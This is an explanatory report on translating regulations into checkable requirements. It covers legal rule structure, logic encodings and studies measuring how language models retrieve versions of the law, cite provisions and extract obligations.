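# Can language models faithfully translate regulation into checkable technical requirements?

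## Legal duties, checkable requirements and what "faithful" means

Regulatory compliance means bringing an organisation, its products and its procedures into line with the law. Legislatures and agencies write regulations in ordinary language so that they cover many cases. Engineers and auditors need narrower statements that they can build to and test as pass or fail. Lawyers and requirements engineers have long translated regulations into such statements by hand. They now give much of this work to language models, which are AI systems that produce text and program code from written instructions. How often the results still match the law is an open question.

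Translation starts from a provision, a numbered unit of a legal text such as an article, a paragraph or an annex entry. A provision may contain an obligation, which is what it requires of a named party under stated conditions. The goal is a checkable requirement, a statement about a system or organisation that a defined test can show to be true or false. A translation that a computer can execute is an encoding. A translation is faithful if it keeps the law's scope, conditions and exceptions, and so gives the same decisions as the law. A translation can meet some of these demands without meeting the others.

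### The parts of a legal rule

The Dutch Environment and Planning Act has a public web portal where people check whether a planned activity needs a permit or a notification. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, uses one of the portal's rules, on wind-turbine noise, as an example. The rule requires anyone planning a turbine to notify the authorities before construction if and only if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor diameter above 2 m, is not part of a wind farm of three or more, and is not in the North Sea.

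The rule has an addressee (whoever plans the turbine), an action (notify), conditions (electricity, rotor size) and exceptions (larger farms, the North Sea). In logic, an exception is simply a negated condition. Lawyers distinguish the two because an exception often shifts the burden of proof to the party who relies on it, which matters when the facts are unknown.

Legislators rarely put all the parts of a duty in one place. The Dutch decree on activities in the living environment has its own notification duty for turbines, with nearly the same parts, but they are spread across several articles in *Integrale tekst Bal Bkl en Ob zoals gewijzigd door de zienswijzenversie*, a text of the turbine provisions with draft amendments merged in. Article 3.11 sets the 2 m threshold and excludes turbines that belong to a North Sea wind farm, a term it defines by reference to another part of the decree.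 Article 3.13 requires a permit for farms of three or more turbines. The duty to notify is in the next chapter, in article 4.427. The fourth paragraph of that article removes the duty wherever chapter 3 requires a permit, but the article doesn't state the three-turbine threshold.

Definitions also affect duties indirectly. They impose none themselves, but they change the meaning of every provision that uses the defined word. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) encountered this in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* when they encoded the Act's rules on citizenship through a parent. Section 50 makes a man the "father" of his legitimate children only, and section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents later marry. Parenthood under the Act can therefore begin after birth, so the team had to revise every rule that mentioned a parent.

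An obligation requires an action, a prohibition forbids one and a permission allows one, but the grammar of a provision does not reliably show which of them it contains. Article 4.427 is worded as a prohibition on running the turbine without having given notice at least four weeks before starting, but for the builder it amounts to an obligation with a deadline. The Nationality Act permits the Secretary of State to read "twelve months" as "six years" in special circumstances, which gives applicants a second route to citizenship that depends on the Secretary of State's decision. Sergot and colleagues wrote this route as a separate rule with that decision as an extra condition. If they had read "may" as "must", they would have created an entitlement that Parliament did not grant.

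### Rules, standards and open texture

Measuring a rotor shows whether it exceeds the decree's 2 m threshold. The decree also contains duties of a different kind. Operators must prevent glare from the blades or limit it "as far as possible" by using non-reflective materials, and must shut a turbine down "without delay" when a defect endangers safety. The rotor threshold is a precise rule because the legislator has decided in advance which facts count. The glare duty is closer to an evaluative standard, which sets an aim and leaves the weighing to whoever applies it.

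The difference is one of degree, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of why in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a motor-car. Roller skates and a child's electric toy car share some features with the plain cases but lack others, and the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether the ban covers them. Hart called this property open texture. More careful drafting can reduce it but not remove it, because the definitions and canons of interpretation a drafter adds also consist of general words.

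Hart traced the problem to two handicaps of lawmakers. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their aim is partly undecided. Someone who bans cars for the sake of quiet, for example, has not yet decided how much quiet to give up for children with toy cars. When the case arises, somebody has to choose, and the choice makes the aim more definite. Even the turbine rule has unclear cases. If one farmer owns two turbines and a neighbour puts up a third beside them, it is unclear whether they count as a farm of three.

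Legal systems handle the uncertainty in different ways. A legislature can require "safe systems" of work and leave an agency to specify what counts as safe in each industry. It can also require reasonable care and let courts decide afterwards whether a person took it, so people may not learn what the law required of them until after the event. Where one consideration nearly always outweighs the rest, as with killing, a simple rule with a few exceptions is enough.

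Hart also described the vice of formalism, which takes some features of the plain case and makes them necessary and sufficient for every future one. This gives certainty, but it settles the hard cases "in advance, but also in the dark". Turning "as far as possible" into a checkable reflectance limit does the same. Sometimes a body with authority has already made such a choice. The decree, for example, accepts a certificate of conformity with a named technical norm as proof that a turbine's design complies. An engineer or a language model that picks a number has no such authority, so the number remains a guess about what a regulator or court would accept.

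### The forms a checkable requirement can take

The most familiar form is a requirement sentence, with one addressee and one action:

> The builder of a wind turbine shall notify the competent authority before construction begins if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor diameter of more than 2 m, does not belong to a wind farm of three or more turbines, and does not stand in the North Sea.

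For a logical formula, let *E* stand for "generates electricity", *R* for "rotor over 2 m", *F* for "in a farm of three or more", *N* for "in the North Sea" and *D* for "a duty to notify exists". Then

*D* ↔ *E* ∧ *R* ∧ ¬*F* ∧ ¬*N*

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The double arrow is a substantive claim: the duty exists in this situation and in no other. A single arrow from right to left would leave open whether something else could trigger it. Longer provisions are easier to read as trees. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, represent a provision as nested AND and OR conditions, with the legal consequence at the root.

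Four yes-or-no inputs give sixteen combinations, and a decision table can cover them all in five rows:

| Generates electricity | Rotor over 2 m | Farm of three or more | In the North Sea | Duty to notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| no | any | any | any | no |
| yes | no | any | any | no |
| yes | yes | yes | any | no |
| yes | yes | no | yes | no |

The Dutch portal itself uses tables of this kind. A "no" in the last column means that there is no duty to notify, but other duties may still apply. Under the decree, a turbine with a small rotor falls outside the designated activity, while a farm of three or more turbines needs a permit, which is a stricter requirement than notification.

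Software testers often write scenarios in a Given-When-Then format, which states the facts, an event and the expected result. For example, given a single turbine on land that generates electricity and has a 3 m rotor, when the builder asks the portal which duties apply, then the answer includes a duty to notify. Each scenario covers one case, so the choice of cases matters. A rotor of exactly 2 m is a better test than one of 3 m, because it catches the mistake of writing "at least 2 m" instead of "more than 2 m".

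As code, here in the logic programming language Prolog, the rule reads:

```
duty_to_notify(T) :-
    generates_electricity(T),
    rotor_diameter_m(T, D), D > 2,
    \+ in_farm_of_three_or_more(T),
    \+ in_north_sea(T).
```

The sign `\+` looks like the formula's ¬ but means "the program cannot prove this", a convention called negation as failure. If nobody has entered the turbine's location, the formula yields no answer, but the program finds no proof that the turbine is at sea and reports a duty. Assuming that an exception doesn't apply unless it is proven is often the right default, but it is a legal decision, and here it follows from the choice of programming language.

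All five forms so far determine whether the duty applies. Testing whether the builder has complied requires more detail than "notify". The decree gives that detail for its own duty, requiring notice at least four weeks before the start, with the turbine's power in kilowatts, the rotor diameter in centimetres, the mast height in metres and the calculated distances for two levels of risk. Graus's collection of 95 official decision models has the same division, with 50 that determine which legal regime applies and 45 that check whether a submission is complete.

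### Encoding law before and after language models

The idea of writing law as logic dates back to at least 1957, when the American scholar Layman Allen argued that symbolic logic could expose unintended ambiguity in legal drafting. He used a truth table, worked out by hand, to prove that a formalised piece of the US tax code was equivalent to the original.

The best-known early encoding is by Sergot and colleagues. During July and August 1983, Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Nationality Act's 73 pages into Prolog without expert legal help. The team estimated that the full Act would take about 500 rules. They chose the Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and too new to have any case law. They left vague terms such as "good character" to the user, so the program could return a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.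 They single out two problems, negation as failure and counterfactual conditions, such as whether a person would have become a citizen if he had not died. Later provisions in the Act also forced changes to the encodings of earlier ones, and by the team's account, once there were hundreds of rules, it was largely luck whether a repair was easy.

Hand encoding continued, but the labour it required kept it on a modest scale. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes government-backed "Rules as Code" programmes in New Zealand, France and Germany, which since 2020 have given legislative drafters visual tools for building decision trees. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) treats manual translation of whole statutes as a limiting assumption, and suggests that a model such as OpenAI's o3 could do part of the encoding. In *DeonticBench* (2026), o3 writes statutes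 as Prolog. A program passes only if it runs cleanly and gives the expected answer to the question at hand, and the model gets one more attempt after a failure.

A model now attempts on request the kind of encoding that took Sadri a summer. The work still involves interpretive choices, and they are now harder to see. Sergot and colleagues published a list of their interpretive choices, with reasons, but Vernie and Grabmair point out that when a model writes the encoding, the choices in it are opaque to the reviewer.

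### Three tests of faithfulness

"Faithful" can mean that every element of the translation traces to the legal text (the tracing test). It can mean that the translation gives the same decision as the law in every case, under a fixed reading of the law (the decision test). Or it can mean that the translation relies on the reading accepted by authorities and in practice (the acceptance test).

The natural encoding of one rule in the Nationality Act passes the tracing test but fails the decision test. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The encoding grants citizenship if *not* [the infant was *not* born to a qualifying parent], and each piece corresponds to words in the Act. But if both "nots" are negation as failure, the program treats whatever it cannot prove as false. When nobody knows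 who the parents are, it cannot prove that a parent qualifies, so it concludes that the infant was not born to a qualifying parent, takes this as the contrary having been shown, and refuses citizenship. Under the Act, the infant should be a citizen. Sergot and colleagues fixed the rule so that the presumption is rebutted only when both parents are known and neither qualifies.

Small paraphrases can do the same damage. Someone working from the Dutch decree might shorten "part of a wind farm in the North Sea" to "in the North Sea". The shortened phrase still traces to article 3.11, but it also exempts North Sea turbines outside wind farms, which the exclusion as worded does not cover.

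A translation can also depart from the text and still give the right outcome. The Nationality Act does not state when a person born in the country acquires citizenship. Sergot and colleagues used the moment of birth, which no phrase in the Act supports but hardly anyone would dispute. For abandoned infants they used the date of discovery, which they admitted was only an approximation because it gives the wrong answer for the days between birth and discovery. Graus found both kinds of mismatch in decision tables written by models. Some tables were close to the official version in structure but gave wrong outcomes, while others had a very different structure and were right every time.

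Neither test checks whether the encoder chose the right reading of the law. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026), a project on the EU's data protection regulation, checks an encoding's form, logic and legal correctness separately, because logically consistent output can still be legally invalid. The 1951 English case *Garner v Burr* is an example. It was an offence to use a "vehicle" on the road without pneumatic tyres, and Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it behind a tractor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* (2002), the magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not regard a chicken coop as a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the decision because the regulations existed partly to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels damage. Both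 courts knew what the word means in English. An encoder who used a dictionary definition of "vehicle", such as a wheeled conveyance for people or goods, could have traced it to the statutory word and applied it correctly, but would still have got the law wrong.

The law in force can also differ from its text when nobody disputes what the words mean. According to the Dutch government's explanatory note to its draft turbine decree, *Ontwerpbesluit windturbines leefomgeving nota van toelichting*, the Council of State ruled on 30 June 2021 that the government should have carried out a strategic environmental assessment before adopting its earlier turbine provisions. The court disapplied them for farms of three or more turbines that needed a permit. From that day on, an exact encoding of those provisions would have given the wrong answer for such farms, although the wording had not changed. A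 reviewer who compared the code only with the text would have found no error.

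## Finding the law that applies and citing it correctly

A translator first has to gather the provisions that govern the case, which are rarely all in one document. For example, determining whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium enterprise in March 2017 takes at least five provisions from four layers of law, according to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026). The statute defines the status. A decree issued under it sets the tests, such as average revenue over three years and total assets below 500 billion won. Annexes to the decree give the revenue ceiling for each industry and explain how to count the revenue of affiliated firms. The fourth layer is the addenda at the end of every Korean amending act or decree. The revenue tests changed in 2015, but an addendum let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March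 2018. A company above the new ceiling could therefore still qualify in March 2017, though nothing in the main text of the statute shows this.

The addendum is a transitional provision, a rule that keeps an earlier legal position in force for some cases after the law has changed. Because of such rules, knowing which text was in force on a given date isn't enough to tell which law applies. A repealed provision can still apply to events that happened before its repeal, and a new one can be in force for some time before it applies to anything. The official consolidated text of the Korean decree keeps every past addendum at its foot, including the 2014 one, which stopped having any effect years ago. The addendum is easy to find, but somebody has to read it to work out whether it matters on the date in question.

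### How retrieval finds provisions and what it misses

A language model can answer a legal question from what it learned in training, or a program can retrieve the relevant legal text and give it to the model with the question. Retrieval programs usually split the law into passages and convert each passage, as well as the question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. They then give the model the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) argues that closeness in meaning is not enough for law, because a correct answer may also depend on whether the provision was valid on a certain date, whether a later act repealed it, and which larger part of the law determines its scope.

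Cross-references are an obvious weak point for similarity search. A search for the Dutch duty to notify would find article 4.427, but the rule that removes the duty for larger farms is in article 3.13, which is about permits and could easily rank too low to be passed on. A retriever can avoid this by following references and delegations as links instead of relying on similarity. The Korean government's law database makes that easier by publishing machine-readable data on which instruments each law delegates to.

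In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested models on 312 German legal questions whose answers depend on a date. A model drafted the questions, and legal experts accepted fewer than half of the drafts. Two of their retrieval methods first discard every version of a provision that was not in force on the date in the question. One then retrieves the six passages closest in meaning, while the other has the model choose from the statute's table of contents. For questions about a single old provision, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the legal basis perfectly 63% of the time with similarity search and 59% with the table of contents. For questions that needed several provisions together, the figures were 20% and 35%. The ranking of the two methods also reversed for ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, though both models scored lower. The sizes of these gaps are rough, because another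 model did the grading, and legal basis was the criterion on which it agreed least with a human expert. Still, choosing from the table of contents seems to find related provisions that similarity search misses.

### Applying the wrong version

A provision usually keeps its number when its content changes. Article 219 of the French tax code set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. The successive versions have almost the same wording, so their embeddings are almost the same, and a similarity search can't distinguish them.

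*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) describes four errors a system can make. It can apply today's text to a past event, or a future text to a present event. It can return the wrong version of an article when asked for the one in force before a particular reform. It can also return only one version when asked to compare the law before and after a reform.

They measured the first of these errors with 209 questions about tax values that have since changed. Eleven models answered from memory, then with the current text of the right article, then with an index of dated versions that supplied the one in force on the date in the question. Mean accuracy was 3.0%, 2.7% and 98.3%, respectively. The two low figures are largely a result of how the questions were selected, so they don't measure how often ordinary legal tools are wrong. The team dropped every question that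 any of the models answered from memory in four tries, and in all but one of the remaining questions the answer no longer appears in the current text. The high figure is more informative because it shows that models read the law well once they have the right version. Even Gemma 3 27B, a small open model, scored 95%. However, 175 of the questions named the article, which made the task easier than it would be for an engineer who doesn't yet know which article applies.

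The German questions are closer to everyday cases because they describe events, and the model must recognise that the date matters. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024 the Civil Code required a signed letter, but since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough. On 115 questions about changes made after the models' training data ended, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40% of the time from memory, 47% with web search and 83% with either form of date-filtered retrieval. Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a guess is often right. The model's reasoning was fully correct in none of the answers from memory, 3% with web search and just under half with date-filtered retrieval. Across the questions about past law, outcome scores with web search were 0.20 to 0.24 points lower on a 0-to-1 scale for events before late October 2014 than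 for later ones, probably because search engines favour recent pages.

All these systems take the date from the question. In a real dispute, someone must first decide which date counts. A court may rule in 2023 on a guarantee given in 2016, even though a new code took effect in between. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, after the 2021 Civil Code had replaced a group of older statutes. The courts had applied the old statutes in half of the cases. The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without any legal text, and had to name the provisions and their versions. A score of 1 means the model cited exactly what the court cited.

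Huang and colleagues ran the test on repeated samples of 100 cases from each half. All nine models scored above 0.70 when the new code applied and below 0.25 when the old law did. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.82 and 0.01, respectively. The models could tell at least 88% of the time whether a provision shown on its own came from the code or an older statute, and they scored above 80% on abstract questions about which law applies when. In the test cases, though, they mostly failed to check which law applied. A short reminder to consider the timing of events and whether the law is retroactive raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.14 to 0.47 on old-law cases and GPT-5.4 from 0.24 to 0.42, though Claude Opus 4.6 only reached 0.11. Newer models do better on these cases even without the reminder, with best scores of 0.41 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Claude Opus 5.5, but both still score about 0.7 on new-law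 cases.

A date filter would not have fixed these errors, because it works only after someone has chosen the date. It is safest for a person to decide which event is legally decisive and record its date, and for software to fetch the versions of the law in force on that date.

### When the stored text is wrong

Date filtering also needs a complete set of dated versions, and Germany, for one, has no official archive of them. German amending laws contain instructions such as "replace 3,000 with 5,000", and somebody has to apply these to the old text, a job called consolidation that can take a long time. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) mentions a telecommunications privacy act that took effect in May 2024 and was still missing from the online consolidated text in July 2025. Courts also make mistakes about which version applies. In 2019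 a German court banned evening matches at a football stadium on the basis of noise limits that a new regulation had replaced two years earlier.

The same team had GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, apply 908 amendments to four major codes. The results matched the true new text exactly in 50.3% of cases overall, and in 20.5% of cases where several amendments built on one another. Automatic similarity scores, averaged over the four codes, ranged from about 88% to 98%, which makes the output look much safer than it is. A legal expert rated 100 of the imperfect texts and found a material change, such as to a threshold or an exception, in 36. Another 12 had more serious errors, such as changing "may" to "must". Most would have been easy to correct once noticed.

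A current model would probably do better, but some of the errors came from the source files. The gazettes were PDFs in several columns, and faulty text extraction particularly hurt results on the Income Tax Act, where only 30% of single amendments came out exactly right. A Japanese program from 2008 reached 99.47% accuracy with sixteen search patterns and no language model, because it worked from structured files. Where a government publishes amendments as structured files, ordinary software looks like the better choice.

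Legislatures also correct errors in published laws, and models often miss the corrections. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models, without giving them any documents, on 59 questions whose answers differed between the text as first published and the corrected text. Of the 127 answers that committed to one version, 57 (45%) gave the uncorrected one. One question concerned an EU regulation on plastics that touch food. All five models answered that a certain laboratory test was not mandatory, as the regulation had first stated. The corrected text makes the test mandatory, so a manufacturer who relied on the models' answer could skip a required test.

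Answer keys go out of date as well. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) wrote 110 questions about the EU's AI Act and based the answers on the law as of 1 May 2026. An amending law with new deadlines and prohibitions entered into force on 27 July, while they were still testing the competing assistants, so an assistant that had picked up the change could have had correct answers marked wrong.

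### Hallucinated citations

A hallucinated citation is a reference to a provision that does not exist or does not support the claim. Early measurements mostly concerned American case law. In 2024 Dahl and colleagues found invented or false legal claims to be pervasive there, and Magesh and colleagues found unsupported claims even in commercial research tools that used retrieval. Compliance work relies more on statutes and regulations, where a citation can go wrong in at least four ways:

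| What is wrong | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The provision does not exist | Article 57 of the Saudi data protection law, which has 43 articles | Looking up the number |
| The provision is real but concerns something else | Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on moving data between services, cited for reporting a data breach | Reading the article |
| The instrument is right but the paragraph is wrong | Article 3(1) of the AI Act cited for the definition of "risk", which is in article 3(2) | Reading the paragraph |
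| The text is superseded | Article 32 of the Saudi law, which an amendment repealed | Checking the version history |

Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely available models, without retrieval, which article of the GDPR or the Saudi law governs a given matter. The models could answer that no such article exists. On direct questions, they named the right article 94 to 100% of the time for the GDPR and 7 to 40% of the time for the Saudi law. Asking in Arabic instead of English made little difference. On answerable questions about the Saudi law, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, which made the errors hard to spot. When asked which article of the Saudi law sets deadlines that are actually in its implementing regulations, such as the 72 hours for reporting a breach, the models made up an answer in six of nine responses.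 These numbers are small, and usage limits cut the study from 720 planned responses to 372.

None of the three was among the strongest models of the time, but better models have the same weakness with less familiar texts. In a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automated Regulatory Gap Analysis*, Mariyanayagam (2026) compared GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 93 information security risks. For each risk, the model had to name the matching clause in ISO/IEC 27002, a widely used international standard, and in the EU agency ENISA's June 2025 guidance on the NIS2 cybersecurity directive. Neither text is legislation, but companies use both to show that they comply. With retrieval, the model had to choose from five clauses that a search had found.

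| Result | GPT-5.1 alone | GPT-5.1 with retrieval | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO: right clause | 43.0% | 79.6% | 86.0% | 84.9% |
| ISO: wrong clause, right family | 39.8% | 12.9% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| ISO: wrong family | 17.2% | 7.5% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| ENISA: right clause | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 35.5% |

Retrieval nearly doubled GPT-5.1's accuracy on the ISO standard but made no real difference to Claude's, which was already high. Without retrieval, neither model could name a correct ENISA clause, probably because the guidance was too recent to be in their training data. Citing the wrong clause from the right family still matters. Clause 8.24 of the ISO standard covers cryptography and clause 8.25 covers secure software development, so an auditor would reject one as evidence for the other.

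The ENISA result also shows that retrieval can fail either because the search misses the right clause or because the model picks the wrong candidate. The search included the right clause among its five candidates for 63.4% of the risks. When it did, the models picked that clause only a little more than half the time, a rate found by dividing the final accuracy by 63.4%. Better search alone would therefore leave many wrong citations.

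One expert wrote both the risks and the answer key, and each risk had a single accepted clause, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been defensible. The thesis reports near-perfect agreement with a second expert, but that expert judged whether the model's clause matched the key, so the agreement confirms the scoring more than the key.

A model's stated confidence doesn't help much in spotting errors. In the Chalmers experiment, the median confidence was 9 out of 10 in all four set-ups, including the one that got most ISO clauses wrong. Alrajeh found that models gave 91% of their fabricated citations a confidence of at least 0.8 out of 1. Specialist products don't always give better answers. Virgolin and colleagues tested five purpose-built assistants, and only two consistently beat general-purpose systems.

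### Checking a citation

Suppose a model writes the requirement "The operator shall notify the authority at least four weeks before starting the turbine" and cites article 4.427 of the Dutch decree. Checking this takes four steps.

1. Does the provision exist? Software can do all of this wherever a structured copy of the law is available. *Bundesrecht* (2026), for example, is an open library that turns abbreviated references to German federal law into a standard form and links them to the provision, down to individual subclauses.

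2. Was it in force, and did it apply? Software can compare a date with the period in which each version was valid. A lawyer has to choose the date and read the transitional provisions. The turbine text used in the previous section has draft amendments merged into it, so a program would find article 4.427 there whether or not that wording ever became law. The check needs the officially published version.

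3. Does the quoted text match? Software should compare the words exactly, ignoring only spacing, and use a text that includes official corrections. A similarity score won't do, since it can be very high when one changed word reverses the meaning. The program should also display the whole provision. A quotation of the duty in article 4.427 could match perfectly and still leave out the exception in the fourth paragraph.

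4. Does the provision support the requirement? This takes legal judgement. The reviewer has to compare the addressee, the action, the conditions and the exceptions, and decide whether the requirement relies on an accepted reading.

Alrajeh seems too optimistic in suggesting that looking up every cited article number before showing it to the user would turn nearly all fabrications into warnings. Many of the wrong citations named real articles, and the study's scoring program caught them only because it already had the right answers. A lookup is more useful if it shows the article's subject next to the number, so a reader can see that an article on data portability has nothing to do with reporting breaches.

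A second model can help with the last step by flagging doubtful citations, but it shouldn't make the final decision. In the German study of dated questions, the grading model's agreement with a legal expert about the legal basis was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Cymbler and colleagues avoided model graders because a grader that is also biased toward current law may miss the error it is supposed to catch.

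All four steps check citations that are already there. A requirement for a Korean company in 2017 could cite the statute, the decree and the annex correctly, pass every step, and still be wrong because nobody checked the addendum. To catch omissions, software can list every provision that refers to the cited one, every instrument issued under it and every addendum to its amendments. A lawyer then has to decide which items on the list change the answer.

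## Extracting the obligations from the text

Once the relevant provisions are collected, most systems extract the obligations in four steps. Software splits the law into sentences or provisions. A model then picks out those that impose an obligation, breaks each obligation into fields, and restates the result as a requirement.

### Breaking an obligation into fields

The fields answer the questions an engineer would ask about a duty. For the Dutch duty to give notice of a wind turbine, they look like this:

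| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Who | Whoever runs the turbine |
| Must do what | Give notice, with the turbine's power, dimensions and risk distances |
| To whom | The competent authority |
| By when | At least four weeks before starting |
| If | The rotor diameter is over 2 m |
| Unless | The turbine belongs to a North Sea wind farm, or chapter 3 requires a permit |

A model that receives only article 4.427 can't complete this table, because the rotor threshold and the permit rule are in chapter 3. A single sentence can leave out even more. *EURO-5K* (Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sentences from EU legislation, includes one that reads in full: "They shall immediately inform the Commission thereof." This doesn't identify who must inform the Commission, or about what.

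The usual remedy is to supply more context. *Enhancing Legal Compliance and Regulation Analysis with Large Language Models* (Hassaniahari, 2026) found that models check data processing agreements better when given whole paragraphs rather than single sentences. *Lost in EU Regulation?* (Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues, 2025) gives the model the sentence, the whole article around it and any paragraphs of the same regulation that the text cites. Its fields are close to those above, except that it treats an exception as a negative condition. The model also has to label where each value came from: the sentence, the surrounding text, a cited provision or background knowledge. In early trials this labelling reduced invented values. It also lets reviewers start with the values labelled as background knowledge.

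The model must first discard text that imposes no duty. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark on US rulemaking, instructs GPT-5-mini to extract obligations only from the part of a document that will become law. Even there, "shall" does not reliably mark a duty. Dal Pont and colleagues collected 729 sentences from the AI Act that contained "shall", "must" or a similar word, and their model classified 634 of them as obligations or prohibitions. Most of the others create a legal status or a competence. A similar provision in the Digital Services Act (DSA) makes a national coordinator responsible for supervision.

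Restating an extracted provision can change its subject. Article 17(1) of the GDPR gives a person the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". The corresponding duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides how the data are used. An engineer needs a third version, specifying what the software must do when it receives an erasure request.

### Precision, recall and the missing obligation

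Suppose a regulation contains 20 obligations and a model returns a list of 18, of which 15 are genuine. Precision is the share of the list that is genuine, here 15/18, or 83%. Recall is the share of the regulation's obligations that the model found, here 15/20, or 75%. Many studies combine the two in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 79%.

The model in this example made three false entries and missed five obligations. A reviewer who compares each entry with its provision will find the false entries, but finding the missed obligations requires rereading the whole regulation, which is the work the model was supposed to save. A missed obligation can also put the organisation in breach without anyone knowing, while an invented one usually wastes effort. Recall therefore matters more than precision for compliance, but studies leave it out more often.

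### How many obligations models find

Koniaris and colleagues measured both for one type of duty, the obligation to report information to a supervising authority. Their collection has 5,253 sentences from 136 EU acts, a third of them reporting obligations. The rest include 532 deliberately difficult cases, such as duties to publish something or to coordinate with another authority. These are three of the results on 788 test sentences, of which 263 were reporting obligations:

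| Method | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword patterns | 60 | 203 | 6 | 91% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with five examples in the prompt | 246 | 17 | 137 | 64% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with further training on the collection | 241 | 22 | 37 | 87% | 92% |

The keyword search produced few false alarms but missed three quarters of the obligations. Further training gave the small Llama model the best F1 score of all the methods, 0.89, but the same model given five examples instead missed slightly fewer obligations. A compliance team with time to clear false alarms might reasonably prefer the five-example version.

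Precision would be lower on a complete law, where far fewer than one sentence in three is a reporting obligation. If one in twenty were, the trained model's error rates would give a precision of about 41%. Actual precision may be higher, since ordinary sentences are probably easier to reject than the difficult ones in the test.

The labels are also open to dispute. Two people checked them independently, and their agreement was only 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the narrow definition of a reporting obligation, which excludes a sentence that lists what an annual report "shall include", even though whoever writes the report has to comply with it. On 257 reporting obligations from financial law labelled by another researcher, recall ranged from 68% to 90%, and the trained Llama model had the lowest. The team inspected misses by a different model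 and found that many fell outside the team's definition.

In *From Regulation to Requirements*, Nair and Anish (2026) gave GPT-5 all 398 provisions of the GDPR and all 574 of the AI Act, one at a time, and asked whether each implied something that a software system must do. Six requirements engineers had labelled the same provisions. The published scores imply that GPT-5 missed six relevant provisions in the GDPR and none in the AI Act. It also wrongly selected 61 provisions from the GDPR, more than a third of its selections there, and 113 from the AI Act, nearly half.

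That is a sensible trade for compliance work. But the engineers had no legal training, and most provisions were labelled by only one of them. If an engineer and GPT-5 both missed a duty, the score doesn't reflect it.

### How well models fill the fields

Finding the sentence that states an obligation is easier than filling in its fields. Dal Pont and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B fill in these fields for the AI Act, the DSA and the GDPR. Four legal experts who hadn't worked on the system graded 30 sentences from each law, with two experts per sentence.

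| Field | AI Act | DSA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | over 99% | 95% | 74% |
| Required action or state | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| What it acts on | 86% | 87% | 77% |
| Standards, methods and deadlines | 89% | 74% | 61% |
| Conditions and exceptions | 89% | 74% | 45% |
| Who benefits | 89% | 74% | 77% |

The order of the columns is surprising, because lawyers often regard the AI Act as the harder text. The team suspects that its prompts are the cause, since it wrote them for the AI Act and took most of the examples from there. *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) found that detailed instructions made more difference for data protection impact assessments, whose contents are less clearly defined, than for compliance documents with an established framework. That paper used a small set of theoretical cases, although its subtitle describes the evaluation as "in industry".

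The grading explains much of the rest. Dal Pont and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if both expert lawyers accepted it. For conditions in the GDPR, the two lawyers agreed with each other 48% of the time, and both accepted the answer 45% of the time. They therefore both rejected it in only about 3% of cases, and in the other 52% one accepted it and the other didn't. The 45% is weak evidence that the model misreads conditions, and better evidence that two lawyers working from the same loose definition of a condition often disagree about what the conditions of a GDPR duty are. A tighter definition might fix that disagreement, but a better model won't.

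The study has no recall figure. Sentences without one of the chosen keywords never reached the model, so a duty worded as "it is forbidden to" would have been excluded.

### Comparing the output with an expert's list

Measuring what a model leaves out requires a full list of the requirements it should have found. In *LLM-assisted Extraction of Regulatory Requirements* (2025), Abualhaija, Ceci and colleagues created such a list for two GDPR rights, access to one's own data and data portability, which lets people take their data to another service. Six experts in law and requirements engineering derived 108 requirements from the regulation, official guidelines, court decisions and legal literature. A system called XTRAREG then used GPT-4o, with retrieval from the same kinds of sources, to generate requirements, and a legal expert graded the results.

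| Result | Access | Portability |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements generated | 22 | 14 |
| Fully correct | 14 | 5 |
| Partly correct | 4 | 7 |
| Incorrect | 4 | 2 |
| Duplicates | 8 | 4 |
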